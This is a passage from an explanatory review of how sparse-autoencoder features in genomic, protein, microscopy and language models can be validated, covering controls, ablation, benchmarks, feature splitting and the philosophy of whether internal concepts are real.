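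One requirement should be that researchers show their test can fail. Before testing the CTCF feature, they could run the whole procedure on a negative control, such as the direction in the model's activations that best predicts GC content. Removing this direction will probably change the model's output, so it should pass the ablation step. But it should not separate occupied from unoccupied sites once the researchers have matched the sites for composition. If it does, the matching has failed, and the CTCF feature passing the same test is weak evidence. They could do the same with a direction that tracks a common repeat family. These controls cover only the confounders that someone thinks of, so genomics specialists still have to decide which ones to include.

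## Which validation steps carry over to other kinds of model?

Researchers who test a CTCF feature have three advantages that are rare elsewhere. They can compute the most obvious confounder, GC content, directly from the sequence. ChIP-seq gives them labels from an assay that doesn't involve the model. And they can edit the DNA or remove the protein from a cell and see what changes. Researchers who study protein and microscopy models have close to the same advantages, while for text models, the advantages depend heavily on the concept being tested.

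### Matched comparisons

For text, the closest equivalents of GC content are word frequency, topic and length. A feature may be more active on deceptive replies than on honest ones only because the deceptive replies in the sample are longer, use rarer words or are mostly about money.

Matching texts on word frequency, topic and length takes much more data than matching sequences on GC content. If GC bins are 0.02 wide, there are at most 50, and about 94% of the sequences in two groups of 5,000 can be matched when each sequence is equally likely to fall in any bin. Ten bands of word frequency, 50 topics and ten bands of length make 5,000 combinations, so under the same assumption only about 48% of the texts in two groups of 5,000 can be matched. Topic is also harder to measure than GC content, since two topic classifiers can sort the same texts differently.

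With language models, researchers can remove topic as a confounder by writing their own text. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests Gemma-2-2B on tasks in which topic can't help. In one task, the prompt contains a string of random words followed by a target word, then repeats the string, and the model has to supply the target. Another task uses rules about invented categories. This approach only works for simple operations such as copying, because random words can't express something like deception.

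For proteins, amino-acid composition and length are as easy to compute as GC content. Shared ancestry is a bigger problem because proteins from one family resemble each other along much of their length, so a supposed zinc-binding feature might just detect a family whose members bind zinc. As with DNA repeats, the best comparison is with relatives that have lost the binding site.

In microscopy, the main nuisance is variation between experiments. Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues (2025), in *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*, studied masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden patches of an image. The images showed cells, many of them with a gene switched off. Stains and lighting differ slightly between experiments, and a linear classifier using the model's activations could identify which of 272 experiments an image came from with 87.8% balanced accuracy, where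 chance is below 0.4%. Donhauser and colleagues therefore took training and test images from different experiments when they trained classifiers to recognize the switched-off gene.

They also used images of untreated cells to rescale the activations before training their dictionary. If $\mu$ is the mean activation of the untreated cells and $U \Lambda U^\top$ is their covariance matrix, the whitened activation is

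$$x' = \Lambda^{-1/2}\, U^\top (x - \mu)$$

Whitening gives the untreated cells' activations a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Suppose the standard deviation was originally 10 along one direction, because the cells are at different stages of cell division, and 1 along another. If switching off a gene shifts the activations by 5 in both directions, the shifts after whitening are 0.5 and 5. For a dictionary trained to minimize squared error, representing the second shift now reduces the error a hundred times as much as representing the first.

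Whitening clearly helped the dictionary preserve more biological information, but it can't replace matching because it shrinks every direction in which untreated cells vary, including directions that matter. PLK1, one of the genes in the study, controls progress through cell division, so whitening may suppress part of its real effect, much as GC matching would suppress part of cisplatin's. The dictionary's reconstructions also kept nearly all the information about which experiment an image came from. Comparing treated and untreated cells within the same experiment would be closer to composition matching.

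### Negative controls

Scrambled labels work for any kind of model, but they miss confounders in every domain. Any network can also be compared with an untrained copy. In the protein study *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou trained an SAE on a version of ESM-2 with shuffled weights and compared its features with Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database. Hundreds of features matched single amino acids but none matched a biological concept, so amino-acid features are not evidence that a model has learned anything.

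This result is much clearer than the one for the Nucleotide Transformer, where classifiers using an untrained copy's activations could still recognize viral DNA moderately well. One likely reason is that those classifiers could combine all the activations, whereas *InterPLM* required a single feature to match a concept with an F1 above 0.5.

The control also helps address a weakness in *InterPLM*'s scoring. One feature was active at two positions in every tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was perfect, but its recall over positions was only 0.011, giving an F1 of about 0.02. Simon and Zou instead counted a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raised the F1 to 1. This rule is reasonable for that feature, but it can also give high scores to features that are active at random. Suppose a label covers 40% of all positions,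 in domains of 200 amino acids. A feature active at a random 2% of positions would be active in 98% of the domains and have an F1 of 0.57, enough to count as a match. Since the shuffled model produced no matches, chance matches of this kind probably contributed little to the real model's results.

### Ablation

Ablation carries over most easily because it needs only the model. Hoang and colleagues used it on three kinds of SAE, all trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each of four tasks, they selected the 4 to 78 features that were active on at least 90% of the prompts. They removed all of these features at the last position of the prompt and measured how often the model still answered correctly. As a control, they removed 20 random sets of the same size, drawn from other features that activated about as often and as strongly.

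In all 12 combinations of task and SAE, removing the selected features left accuracy about four standard deviations or more below the control average. With the top-k SAE, removing nine features cut accuracy on a labelling task from 100% to 18.4%, compared with 93.6% for the controls. The smallest drop left accuracy at 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the controls.

Unlike Ali's randomly selected features, these control features were matched to the selected ones, though the match can't have been exact. The selected set contained every feature that met the activity criteria, so every control feature had failed at least one of them. In the top-k SAE, the copying set had five features and the labelling set had nine. Their reported overlap means that four features were in both sets, so calling those four "copying features" would be too narrow.

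Hoang and colleagues also examined which output words changed when they removed a feature. Few features pushed the output in the same direction every time, which makes sense for copying because the right answer depends on the prompt. A genomic language model may contain similar features that help it copy one repeat from another in the same window. Removing such a feature would worsen predictions at CTCF motifs inside repeats, even though the feature has nothing to do with CTCF.

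Protein language models predict hidden amino acids much as the Nucleotide Transformer predicts hidden DNA, so the same procedure works for them. A masked autoencoder outputs pixels, so researchers would be able to remove a feature and see which part of a cell changes. Donhauser and colleagues instead rely on correlations. For example, they examined a feature linked to genes that hold neighbouring cells together. In five images, an expert identified 31 cells that the treatment seemed to have missed, and 27 were dark in the feature's heat map. That supports an encoding claim but can't show that the model uses the feature.

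### Replication across models and dictionaries

Tests are easiest to repeat on language models, because many models and ready-made SAEs are public. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, a July 2026 study, applied the matched-control test described earlier to eight combinations of model and SAE. For seven combinations, the researchers tested all available layers, 208 in total. In 178 of these layers, ablating features that respond to a single word lowered that word's score significantly more than ablating the controls did. For the eighth combination, GPT-2 Small, they tested one layer, which also passed.

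They also read predictions directly from the ablated layer and measured how often the word kept roughly its old rank. A high percentage means that the rest of the activation already contained enough information about the word.

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Word kept roughly its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
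| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

According to the abstract, a feature's causal role depends on the SAE family even on the same base model, and LlamaScope features in particular are redundant. But none of these seven combinations applies LlamaScope to a Gemma model, or another family to a Llama model, so the difference could come from the models. The two Gemma-3-1B rows provide better evidence because they share a model. Features from one SAE family passed in about a third of the layers, and features from the other passed in nearly three quarters. A claim that a model uses a feature therefore has to specify the SAE as well as the model.

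The test is partly circular because the researchers chose features whose directions resemble the model's vector for the word. Removing such a direction could lower the word's score regardless of the feature's role. To check this, they compared the features with others whose directions were equally close to a word's vector, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine cases.

Replication is harder to judge in the other fields. *InterPLM* used the smallest ESM-2, with 8 million parameters, and the later *ProtSAE* used one with 15 billion. Because they also used different SAEs and labels, agreement between them is only weak support. In microscopy, Donhauser and colleagues compared their new dictionary method with a top-k SAE and found that the new method's features separated cell types and treatments better. However, 8,026 of the top-k SAE's 8,192 features were almost never active after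 whitening, so the comparison was with only 166 working features.

The new method also reconstructed the activations better, but this may be weak evidence that it learned the true features. It is based on matching pursuit, which repeatedly selects the directions that best fit what is still unexplained. In simulations, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026, *SynthSAEBench*) found that SAEs of this type can improve reconstruction by exploiting noise from overlapping features without learning the true ones.

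### Labels that don't depend on the model

Some text concepts have good independent labels. Anyone can check whether a text contains a given word or which country a city is in. Deception has nothing comparable to ChIP-seq. Researchers can check whether a model's statement is false and whether someone instructed it to lie, but neither is the same as deception:

| Model's reply | False? | Told to lie? | Deceptive? |
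|---|---|---|---|
| A lie on request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An honest mistake | Yes | No | No |
| A liar's lines in a story | Yes | Yes | No |
| A true answer chosen to mislead | No | No | Yes |

A data set containing only honest answers and lies told on request can't distinguish a feature for deception from one for falsehood or for the instruction to lie. Other kinds of example would help, but to label them as deceptive or not, someone has to judge what the model represents as true and why it produced the reply. The evidence for that judgement is the model's behaviour and activations, which the feature was supposed to explain. In genomics, researchers can find where CTCF binds without such a judgement, by using an antibody to pull the protein and its attached DNA out of cells.

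Protein labels are only partly independent of the sequence. ESM-2 was not trained on Swiss-Prot's annotations, but curators assign many of them by comparing sequences. Like matches to a position weight matrix, these labels can repeat information already in the sequence. Annotations based on a measured structure or a binding experiment are more independent.

Labels also stop being an independent check on an SAE once they have been used to train it. *ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reserved some features for known protein functions and trained them to predict the annotations. The resulting SAE predicted function with an AUC of 0.797, compared with 0.565 for an ordinary top-k SAE. But a linear probe, which also uses the labels, reached 0.751 and had a larger area under the precision-recall curve than *ProtSAE* (0.522 against 0.487). Most of the gain over ordinary SAEs therefore probably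 comes from the labels.

Two further results suggest that the labelled directions aren't the ones an SAE would learn without supervision. When Liu and colleagues let the reconstruction objective adjust these directions, the AUC fell sharply. The SAE relied more on its other features unless the researchers forced it to use the labelled ones in the reconstruction. *ProtSAE* may be useful for steering a protein model, but its agreement with the annotations isn't evidence that ESM-2 organizes its activations this way. The main comparisons also don't show how much the supervised features can extract from an untrained copy of ESM-2.

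Microscopy has the best labels of the three fields, because experimenters know which gene they tried to switch off in each sample. The labels are imperfect for single cells, since the treatment doesn't work in some of them, but the labels don't depend on the image or the model.

### What the language-model benchmarks can tell apart

RAVEL uses facts about cities as independent labels. It tests the kind of edit described for the frozen SAEs, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it gives for Paris. Researchers copy the part of the activations that supposedly represents the country from a run on Tokyo into a run on Paris. This tests both whether the model uses that part to determine the country and whether changing it leaves other attributes alone.

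*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a wider benchmark that includes RAVEL. It has two tracks, one for finding the components that perform a task and one for finding variables inside the activations. In the second track, SAE features did no better than the model's own neurons. The best method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses labelled examples to learn a rotation of the activation space in which swapping a few dimensions has the intended effect.

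*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports newer results from an open competition on *MIB*. For Llama-3.1-8B, the table shows the percentage of swaps that had the expected effect, averaged over layers. The last column is for the carried 1 in two-digit addition.

| What researchers swap | Continent | Country | Language | Carried 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
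| The whole activation vector | 53 | 47 | 47 | 35 |
| Selected SAE features | 64 | 50 | 55 | 38 |
| Selected neurons | 68 | 53 | 58 | 47 |
| Dimensions found by DAS | 75 | 58 | 63 | 54 |
| DAS with a nonlinear step | 84 | 70 | 72 | 53 |

Swapping the whole vector can't separate a city's country from its language, so it serves as a baseline. Swapping only SAE features beats this baseline by just three points for the country. This is a poor result for the most popular tool in genomic interpretability, although a swap may fail because of the particular SAE used.

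The nonlinear method in the last row did best on the RAVEL tasks, but only one team entered this track. Its success is also hard to interpret because, as Arad and colleagues warn, a sufficiently flexible method can learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. Testing the method on an untrained copy of the model would be a useful control here too. If the method also succeeds with random weights, its score is weak evidence of what the trained model has learned.

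SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs, is in worse shape. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of its tests. Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two single scores have to differ by about

$$t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is reliable. For RAVEL's combined score, this threshold was only 0.004. For its "cause" component, which measures whether the intended change happens, it was 0.075. Since the combined score averages this component with the one for leaving other facts alone, the two must have moved in opposite directions, so a paper that reports only one of them could easily mislead.

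Two tests failed more basic checks, and Chanin recommends abandoning both. Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the features associated with one class, such as a profession, and measures whether this damages a classifier for that class more than classifiers for others. Spurious Correlation Removal measures whether removing features for a misleading cue makes a biased classifier less biased. When Chanin removed 500 features at a time, scores on both tests fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that training made the SAEs worse. On simulated activations with known features, Spurious Correlation Removal at its standard setting ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

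This matters for genomics because Kendiukhov's specificity ratio for Geneformer, like Targeted Probe Perturbation, compares the damage to the intended target with the damage elsewhere. Nobody has checked whether a perfect dictionary would get the best score on that ratio.

The most reliable test was a version of probing that uses 113 data sets instead of five. But probing can't distinguish SAEs well when they all score near 100%. In the simulations, probes with 16 features were over 99% accurate for almost every SAE, while the average similarity between learned and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. RAVEL needs a real language model, so Chanin couldn't check it against known features.

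### Experiments on the subject matter

Researchers can test a claim about a genomic model by experimenting on DNA, but the equivalent experiment for a language model isn't always clear. If a feature supposedly represents the sentiment of a review, the subject matter is how people read it, so researchers can change a sentence and ask readers. If a feature supposedly represents which country a city is in, researchers can't change the city's location, but it is already known, so no experiment is needed. If the claim is about a model's own deception, the model is the subject matter, and every experiment on it is another intervention on the same network.

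Protein features are easier to test in the laboratory than CTCF features. Whether a protein binds zinc doesn't depend on a chromosome or a cell type, so researchers can mutate the site where the feature is active, purify the protein and measure binding in a test tube. *ProtSAE*'s steering results still need this kind of test. Liu and colleagues hid half of each of seven sequences, activated a feature and let the model fill in the gaps. The completed sequences were structurally closer to natural proteins with the desired function. One closely resembled a natural protein in shape (0.829 on a scale where 1 is identical), although only 30% of the sequence matched. But these comparisons are computed, and proteins with similar shapes can have different functions. Activating unrelated features equally strongly would show whether the improvement is specific to the chosen feature.

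Microscopy data can already include the intervention, as when the images show cells with particular genes switched off. To test whether the feature represents cell-to-cell contact, researchers could choose genes of unknown function whose images activate it, then measure directly whether switching those genes off weakens the contacts between cells. They should also test some genes whose images barely activate the feature.

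### What genomics could borrow

Genomics researchers could follow language-model research and build networks with known mechanisms. Planting a motif in the training data doesn't guarantee that the network learns it, as the height study showed. InterpBench, a collection of small transformers, avoids this problem because researchers trained them to carry out known computations in known components. For a genomic equivalent, researchers would train a small network so that one chosen direction represents an invented motif and swapping along that direction changes the output accordingly. They would then know the correct answer for both the encoding claim and the use claim.

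The *MIB* results show why testing methods on a network with a known mechanism would be worthwhile. On GPT-2, a method that estimates the effect of replacing activations with their average was much further from the full model's behaviour than a more elaborate method (0.29 against 0.03). On InterpBench, where the mechanism is known and higher scores are better, it did slightly better than the elaborate method (0.78 against 0.71). The GPT-2 score comes from swapping in activations from altered prompts, which favours methods that rank components by the same kind of swap, and nobody would notice this without a known mechanism to compare against. A network forced into a tidy mechanism may be easier to interpret than a natural one, so good results on it are only a minimum requirement.

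RAVEL's swaps would also work for DNA. Researchers could take two sequences that each contain a CTCF site and a GATA1 site, with a strong CTCF motif in one sequence and a weak one in the other, and swap the supposed CTCF feature between the sequences. Predictions around the CTCF site should change, while those around the GATA1 site should stay the same.

The table shows how far each step carries over.

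| Step | What it needs | Text | Proteins | Microscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched comparison | Confounders that researchers can measure | Good for designed prompts, poor for natural text | Good for composition and length, harder for shared ancestry | Good within one experiment |
| Negative controls | A case where the effect should be absent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ablation | Access to activations and a meaningful output | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the output is pixels |
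| Replication | Several models and dictionaries | Easy | Possible, but both SAE studies use ESM-2 | Harder, with fewer public models |
| Independent label | A measurement that doesn't involve the model | Yes for facts and words, no for deception | Partly, because many annotations come from sequence comparison | Yes, the gene that experimenters switched off |
| Experiment on the subject matter | A system that researchers can change | Only for some concepts, by asking readers | Yes, often in a test tube | Yes, by switching off further genes |

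## When does an apparent internal concept count as real?

Even if a CTCF feature passes every test described so far, a researcher could still doubt that the model contains a concept of CTCF sites. The feature may just reflect a convenient way of dividing the activations, and another SAE might have divided them differently.

Realists hold that a network has parts with definite boundaries and that a good method discovers them. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take this view and accept an explanation only if it refers to real entities inside the model, traces an unbroken causal chain from cause to effect, and makes predictions that could fail. The opposing view is that a concept is a way of describing the network and is real only to the extent that it supports accurate predictions.

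Researchers have proposed at least six criteria for counting an internal concept as real: they can decode it, the model uses it, it matches something in the world, it recurs when they repeat the search, it is the unique solution under stated assumptions, and it supports predictions on new inputs. A feature can meet any one of these criteria without being the concept it appears to be.

### Decoding, use and a match with the world

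On one view, to represent something is to carry information about it, as smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer carries information about temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that if this view is right, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world, and probes are relevant evidence of whether they do.

But carrying information is very easy. If no two DNA sequences $S$ produce the same activations $h(S)$, then for any property $Z$ of the sequence, such as the presence of a CTCF motif, the mutual information is

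$$I(h(S);\, Z) = I(S;\, Z)$$

If a network gives different sequences different activations, those activations carry exactly as much information about the motif as the DNA itself, even if the network is untrained. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) derives this result for word embeddings and sentences. One could also require that a simple classifier be able to extract the information, but that is a requirement about how the network stores it and needs its own justification.

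Requiring that the model use a feature is a stronger criterion, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi's demand for a causal chain includes it. But a feature can meet this criterion and still have the wrong name, as the examples of GC content and the "Donkey Kong transistors" showed.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) lists accuracy and use among its criteria. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because a feature can be accurate without affecting the output, like the counting feature that Menon and colleagues found in their arithmetic language. Requiring accuracy can also be too strict. Eighteenth-century chemists had a concept of phlogiston and used it to explain burning, even though no such substance exists.

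### One CTCF feature or three?

A real concept should reappear after retraining the SAE with a different random initialization or dictionary size. Dictionary size complicates this test because one feature in a small dictionary can split into several narrower ones in a larger one, which is known as feature splitting.

In an invented example, a small dictionary has one feature that is active at all 10,000 CTCF motifs in a test set. Three other features mark whether a site is near a gene start, inside a repeat, or in an enhancer. The SAE therefore needs two active features to describe each site. A larger dictionary has room for combined features, such as "CTCF motif near a gene start", so it needs only one active feature per site.

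| Dictionary | Feature | Active at | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | CTCF motif | 10,000 sites | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Large | CTCF motif near a gene start | 5,000 sites | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Large | CTCF motif inside a repeat | 3,000 sites | 1 | 0.3 | 0.46 |
| Large | CTCF motif in an enhancer | 2,000 sites | 1 | 0.2 | 0.33 |

Both dictionaries describe the same model activations perfectly, but a researcher who requires an F1 above 0.9 would find a CTCF feature only in the small one.

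Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, studied this effect of dictionary size in language models. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones). An earlier study had found that a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text in a larger dictionary.

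Leask and colleagues tested completeness by inserting features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A feature that improved the reconstruction added information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that worsened it duplicated similar information already there, which the combined SAE then counted twice. Features tended to improve the reconstruction if their directions had a cosine similarity below about 0.7 with every feature in the smaller SAE. In one GPT-2 SAE, 657 of the 1,536 features had no close match in an SAE half the size. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure". On texts where it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 22% higher than on other texts, while the larger SAE's error was 13% higher.

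The combined CTCF features would fall on the other side of the threshold. If the motif's direction has length 1 and the surroundings are represented by a perpendicular direction of length 0.5, the cosine between the motif feature and a combined one is $1/\sqrt{1.25} \approx 0.89$. By this measure, the three CTCF features would be new versions of the old one rather than discoveries.

To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of the first. The second SAE represented each direction as a sum of about four components from a dictionary of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into components for science, famous people, Germany and astronomy, but also electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against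 20% by chance.

The components explained 55% of the variance in the feature directions, whereas sums of four directions from a random dictionary of this size would explain only about 6%. But the remaining 45% could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Even a complete breakdown wouldn't show that the Einstein feature is unreal, just as water molecules are still real even though they consist of atoms. The experiments are, however, evidence against the hope that a large enough SAE will produce a single correct list of features. Leask and colleagues tested only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they remain unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

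### How consistent can features be?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, object to the pessimism about unstable features. In their view, researchers can measure consistency and improve it. They train two SAEs of the same size from different random starts, match each feature $a_i$ of the first with a different feature $a'_{\sigma(i)}$ of the second, and average the cosine similarities under the best overall matching:

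$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|\langle a_i,\, a'_{\sigma(i)}\rangle|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert a'_{\sigma(i)}\rVert}$$

The score is 1 if the dictionaries are identical apart from the order, sign and length of their directions. It was about 0.80 for top-k SAEs with 16,384 features trained on the small language model Pythia-160M. Two random dictionaries of this size would score no more than about 0.15. Similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model describe the features in each matched pair and rate the similarity of the descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 made up 83% of the total, and a sample of 20 of them averaged 8.3. The least similar pairs averaged 1.7.

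Rare features were less stable:

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Average cosine between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

CTCF has about one recognizable sequence per 27,000 bases, which would be about 220 sites per million six-base tokens and would put its feature in the middle row. A feature for a factor with a tenth as many sites would be one row higher, where similarity is on average a quarter short of a perfect match. The exact values won't apply to DNA, but researchers studying a rare factor should expect less agreement between runs.

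The score of 0.80 is also close to a best case, because Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. More importantly, they compared only dictionaries of the same size. If every small dictionary contained one CTCF feature and every large one contained three, consistency would be perfect at both sizes, and we still wouldn't know which number was right. Their result therefore addresses the concern that features depend on the random start, but not the concern that they depend on dictionary size.

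A feature that recurs across runs can still be misleading. Every run on the same genome includes the same repeats, so a feature for a repeat family that contains CTCF-like sequences will recur and could be mistaken for a CTCF feature. Runs can also differ when their features are accurate. In one simulation, Song and colleagues gave the SAE 160 features to represent 80 true ones. Its dictionary matched the true features closely (0.95), but two runs matched each other less well (0.77) because they used the spare features differently.

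### Incompatible explanations that pass the same test

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine it uniquely. In the equation $y = abx$, for example, measurements of $x$ and $y$ determine the product $ab$ but not $a$ and $b$ separately. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable, meaning that only one explanation passes once researchers agree on the behaviour to explain and the tests to apply.

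A very small network shows how two can pass. The network predicts high activity only if three motifs are all present. It has three hidden units, each of which is 1 if its motif is present and 0 if not, and an output unit that turns on when their sum is 3. Two researchers propose different accounts of how it works:

- **Explanation A:** the network first determines whether motifs 1 and 2 form a pair, then checks for motif 3.
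- **Explanation B:** the network first determines whether motifs 2 and 3 form a pair, then checks for motif 1.

They test A and B with swaps like those in RAVEL. To test A, they copy units 1 and 2 from a run on another sequence, since these units supposedly hold the answer to "is there a pair?". To test B, they copy units 2 and 3. In the table, the original sequence has motifs 1 and 3, and the other sequence has motifs 1 and 2.

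| Explanation | Original units | Copied from | Units after the swap | Predicted output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 1 | **1, 1**, 0 | **1, 1**, 1 | Pair present, motif 3 present: on | On |
| B | 1, 0, 1 | 1, **1, 0** | 1, **1, 0** | Pair absent: off | Off |

Explanations A and B both correctly predict the output for all 64 combinations of original and other sequence. But they contradict each other about what the network does first, and both are wrong, because the network just adds three numbers.

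Both would fail a stricter test. If the network had reduced motifs 1 and 2 to "pair" or "no pair", there would be a stage before the output where sequences with only motif 1, only motif 2 or neither had the same activations. This network has no such stage. Méloux and colleagues suggest similar, stricter criteria, under which an explanation has to account for all of the network's states.

The researchers trained small networks to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. In a network with two hidden layers of three units, they listed every possible circuit, meaning a subset of the units and connections that links inputs to output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms, and found 159 places in the network where one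 of them passed every swap test. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity. XOR is an unusually weak test because it has only four possible inputs apart from noise. A genomic model has vastly more possible inputs, so researchers can rule out more explanations, but nobody has shown that only one would remain.

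### Mappings that are too flexible

In the three-motif example, the researchers could read each explanation's variables directly from the units. Researchers often allow a more general mapping that transforms the activations, swaps part of the result and then transforms it back. Distributed alignment search, the method that did well on *MIB*, uses a rotation as the transformation. An explanation that passes the swap tests under such a mapping is called a causal abstraction of the network.

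In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without any limit on the mapping, practically any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer has activations that lead to each possible output. A flexible mapping can then work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activations, computes the value of the algorithm's variable, and after the swap picks activations that produce the required output. The algorithm could therefore pass as a causal abstraction even if the network computes its outputs in a different way.

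They also showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. Pythia models had to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the two names. With a flexible mapping, models with random weights passed 100% of the swap tests, although they couldn't do the task at all. With rotations, the pass rate was near 100% only for the fully trained model and otherwise roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task.

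The flexible mapping failed on test sentences containing names it had not seen in training. This suggests that a practical safeguard for genomics is to learn the mapping on some motifs and repeat families and test it on others. An SAE feature is much less flexible because it is a single direction. But that protection comes from assuming that the network stores concepts as directions, and Sutter and colleagues point out strong evidence against this for some concepts.

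### When is a unique solution the right one?

Song and colleagues cite a theorem showing that, under stronger assumptions, only one dictionary is possible, apart from the order and scale of its features. Each activation must be a sum of at most $k$ features, different sums must never give the same activation, and the SAE must reconstruct every activation perfectly. The data must also cover enough combinations of features, and for a dictionary of $n$ features, a suitable set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples is sufficient.

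In their smallest simulation, which had 16 features with three active at a time, that is about 940,000 examples. They used 50,000, and the top-k SAE still recovered the true features almost perfectly (0.97), so the theorem requires more data than is necessary. For a dictionary of 16,384 features, however, it would require about $3.6 \times 10^{16}$ examples even if only two features were active at a time, and they trained on 500 million tokens. Real SAEs also never reconstruct everything perfectly. The theorem shows that a unique answer is possible, but it doesn't guarantee that a trained SAE has found it.

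A method with the wrong assumptions can also easily produce a unique solution. Principal component analysis, whose solution is usually unique, finds the direction along which data vary most, then the next one perpendicular to it, and so on. Suppose the activations vary equally and independently along two true directions 60 degrees apart. The first principal component then lies exactly halfway between them, and the second is perpendicular to the first, so every laboratory would find the same two wrong directions.

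### Dennett's real patterns

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett takes an intermediate position in a similar dispute about whether beliefs exist. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which aren't physical parts of objects but are useful for describing real forces. The centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks Dennett has ever lost is just as well defined, but nobody has any use for it. A random direction in a network's activations is similarly well defined but usually useless.

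Dennett considers a picture made of 900 black or white dots. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars, "ten black, ten white, and so on" is a much shorter description. If some dots break the pattern, one can still send the rule with a list of exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if no one ever finds that description.

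If a random fraction $q$ of the dots is wrong, the exceptions take about

$$900 \times \big[-q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)\big]$$

bits. That is about 73 bits for 1% noise and 730 for 25%, so the pattern is real in both cases. At 50% noise, the exceptions alone take 900 bits, and there is no pattern left.

Several descriptions of the same data can be shorter than the dot-by-dot list, so Dennett's criterion allows for more than one real pattern. Both CTCF dictionaries would qualify, and the amount of data determines which one gives the shorter description. Suppose naming one of about 8,000 features takes 13 bits, each activation value takes 8 bits, and each direction consists of 1,000 8-bit numbers. Adding the three combined features to the dictionary then takes 24,000 bits, but it saves 21 bits at every site because the SAE uses one active feature instead of two. The saving is 210,000 bits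 with 10,000 sites but only 21,000 bits with 1,000 sites, so in the smaller dataset the single CTCF feature gives the shorter description. Dennett can count both patterns as real in either case, so he doesn't have to say that the number of concepts in a fixed network depends on how much DNA someone has run through it, which a realist would find strange.

This tolerance is also the criterion's main weakness, because almost any regularity allows some compression, including those that interpretability researchers call artefacts. Millhouse (2021) proposes a more demanding version, in which a system clearly instantiates a pattern if a short program can translate the system's states into the pattern. This gives a principled reason to distrust the mappings in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, since a mapping that finds an algorithm in a random network has to contain much of the algorithm itself.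 An SAE feature in a layer of 1,000 dimensions, by comparison, takes about 1,000 numbers to specify. However, Millhouse's version doesn't specify how short the program must be.

### A useful feature with the wrong name

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, and the system must use that information to perform its task. The activations must also be able to misrepresent the property, by leading the rest of the network to treat an input as having it when it doesn't. Harding presents these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

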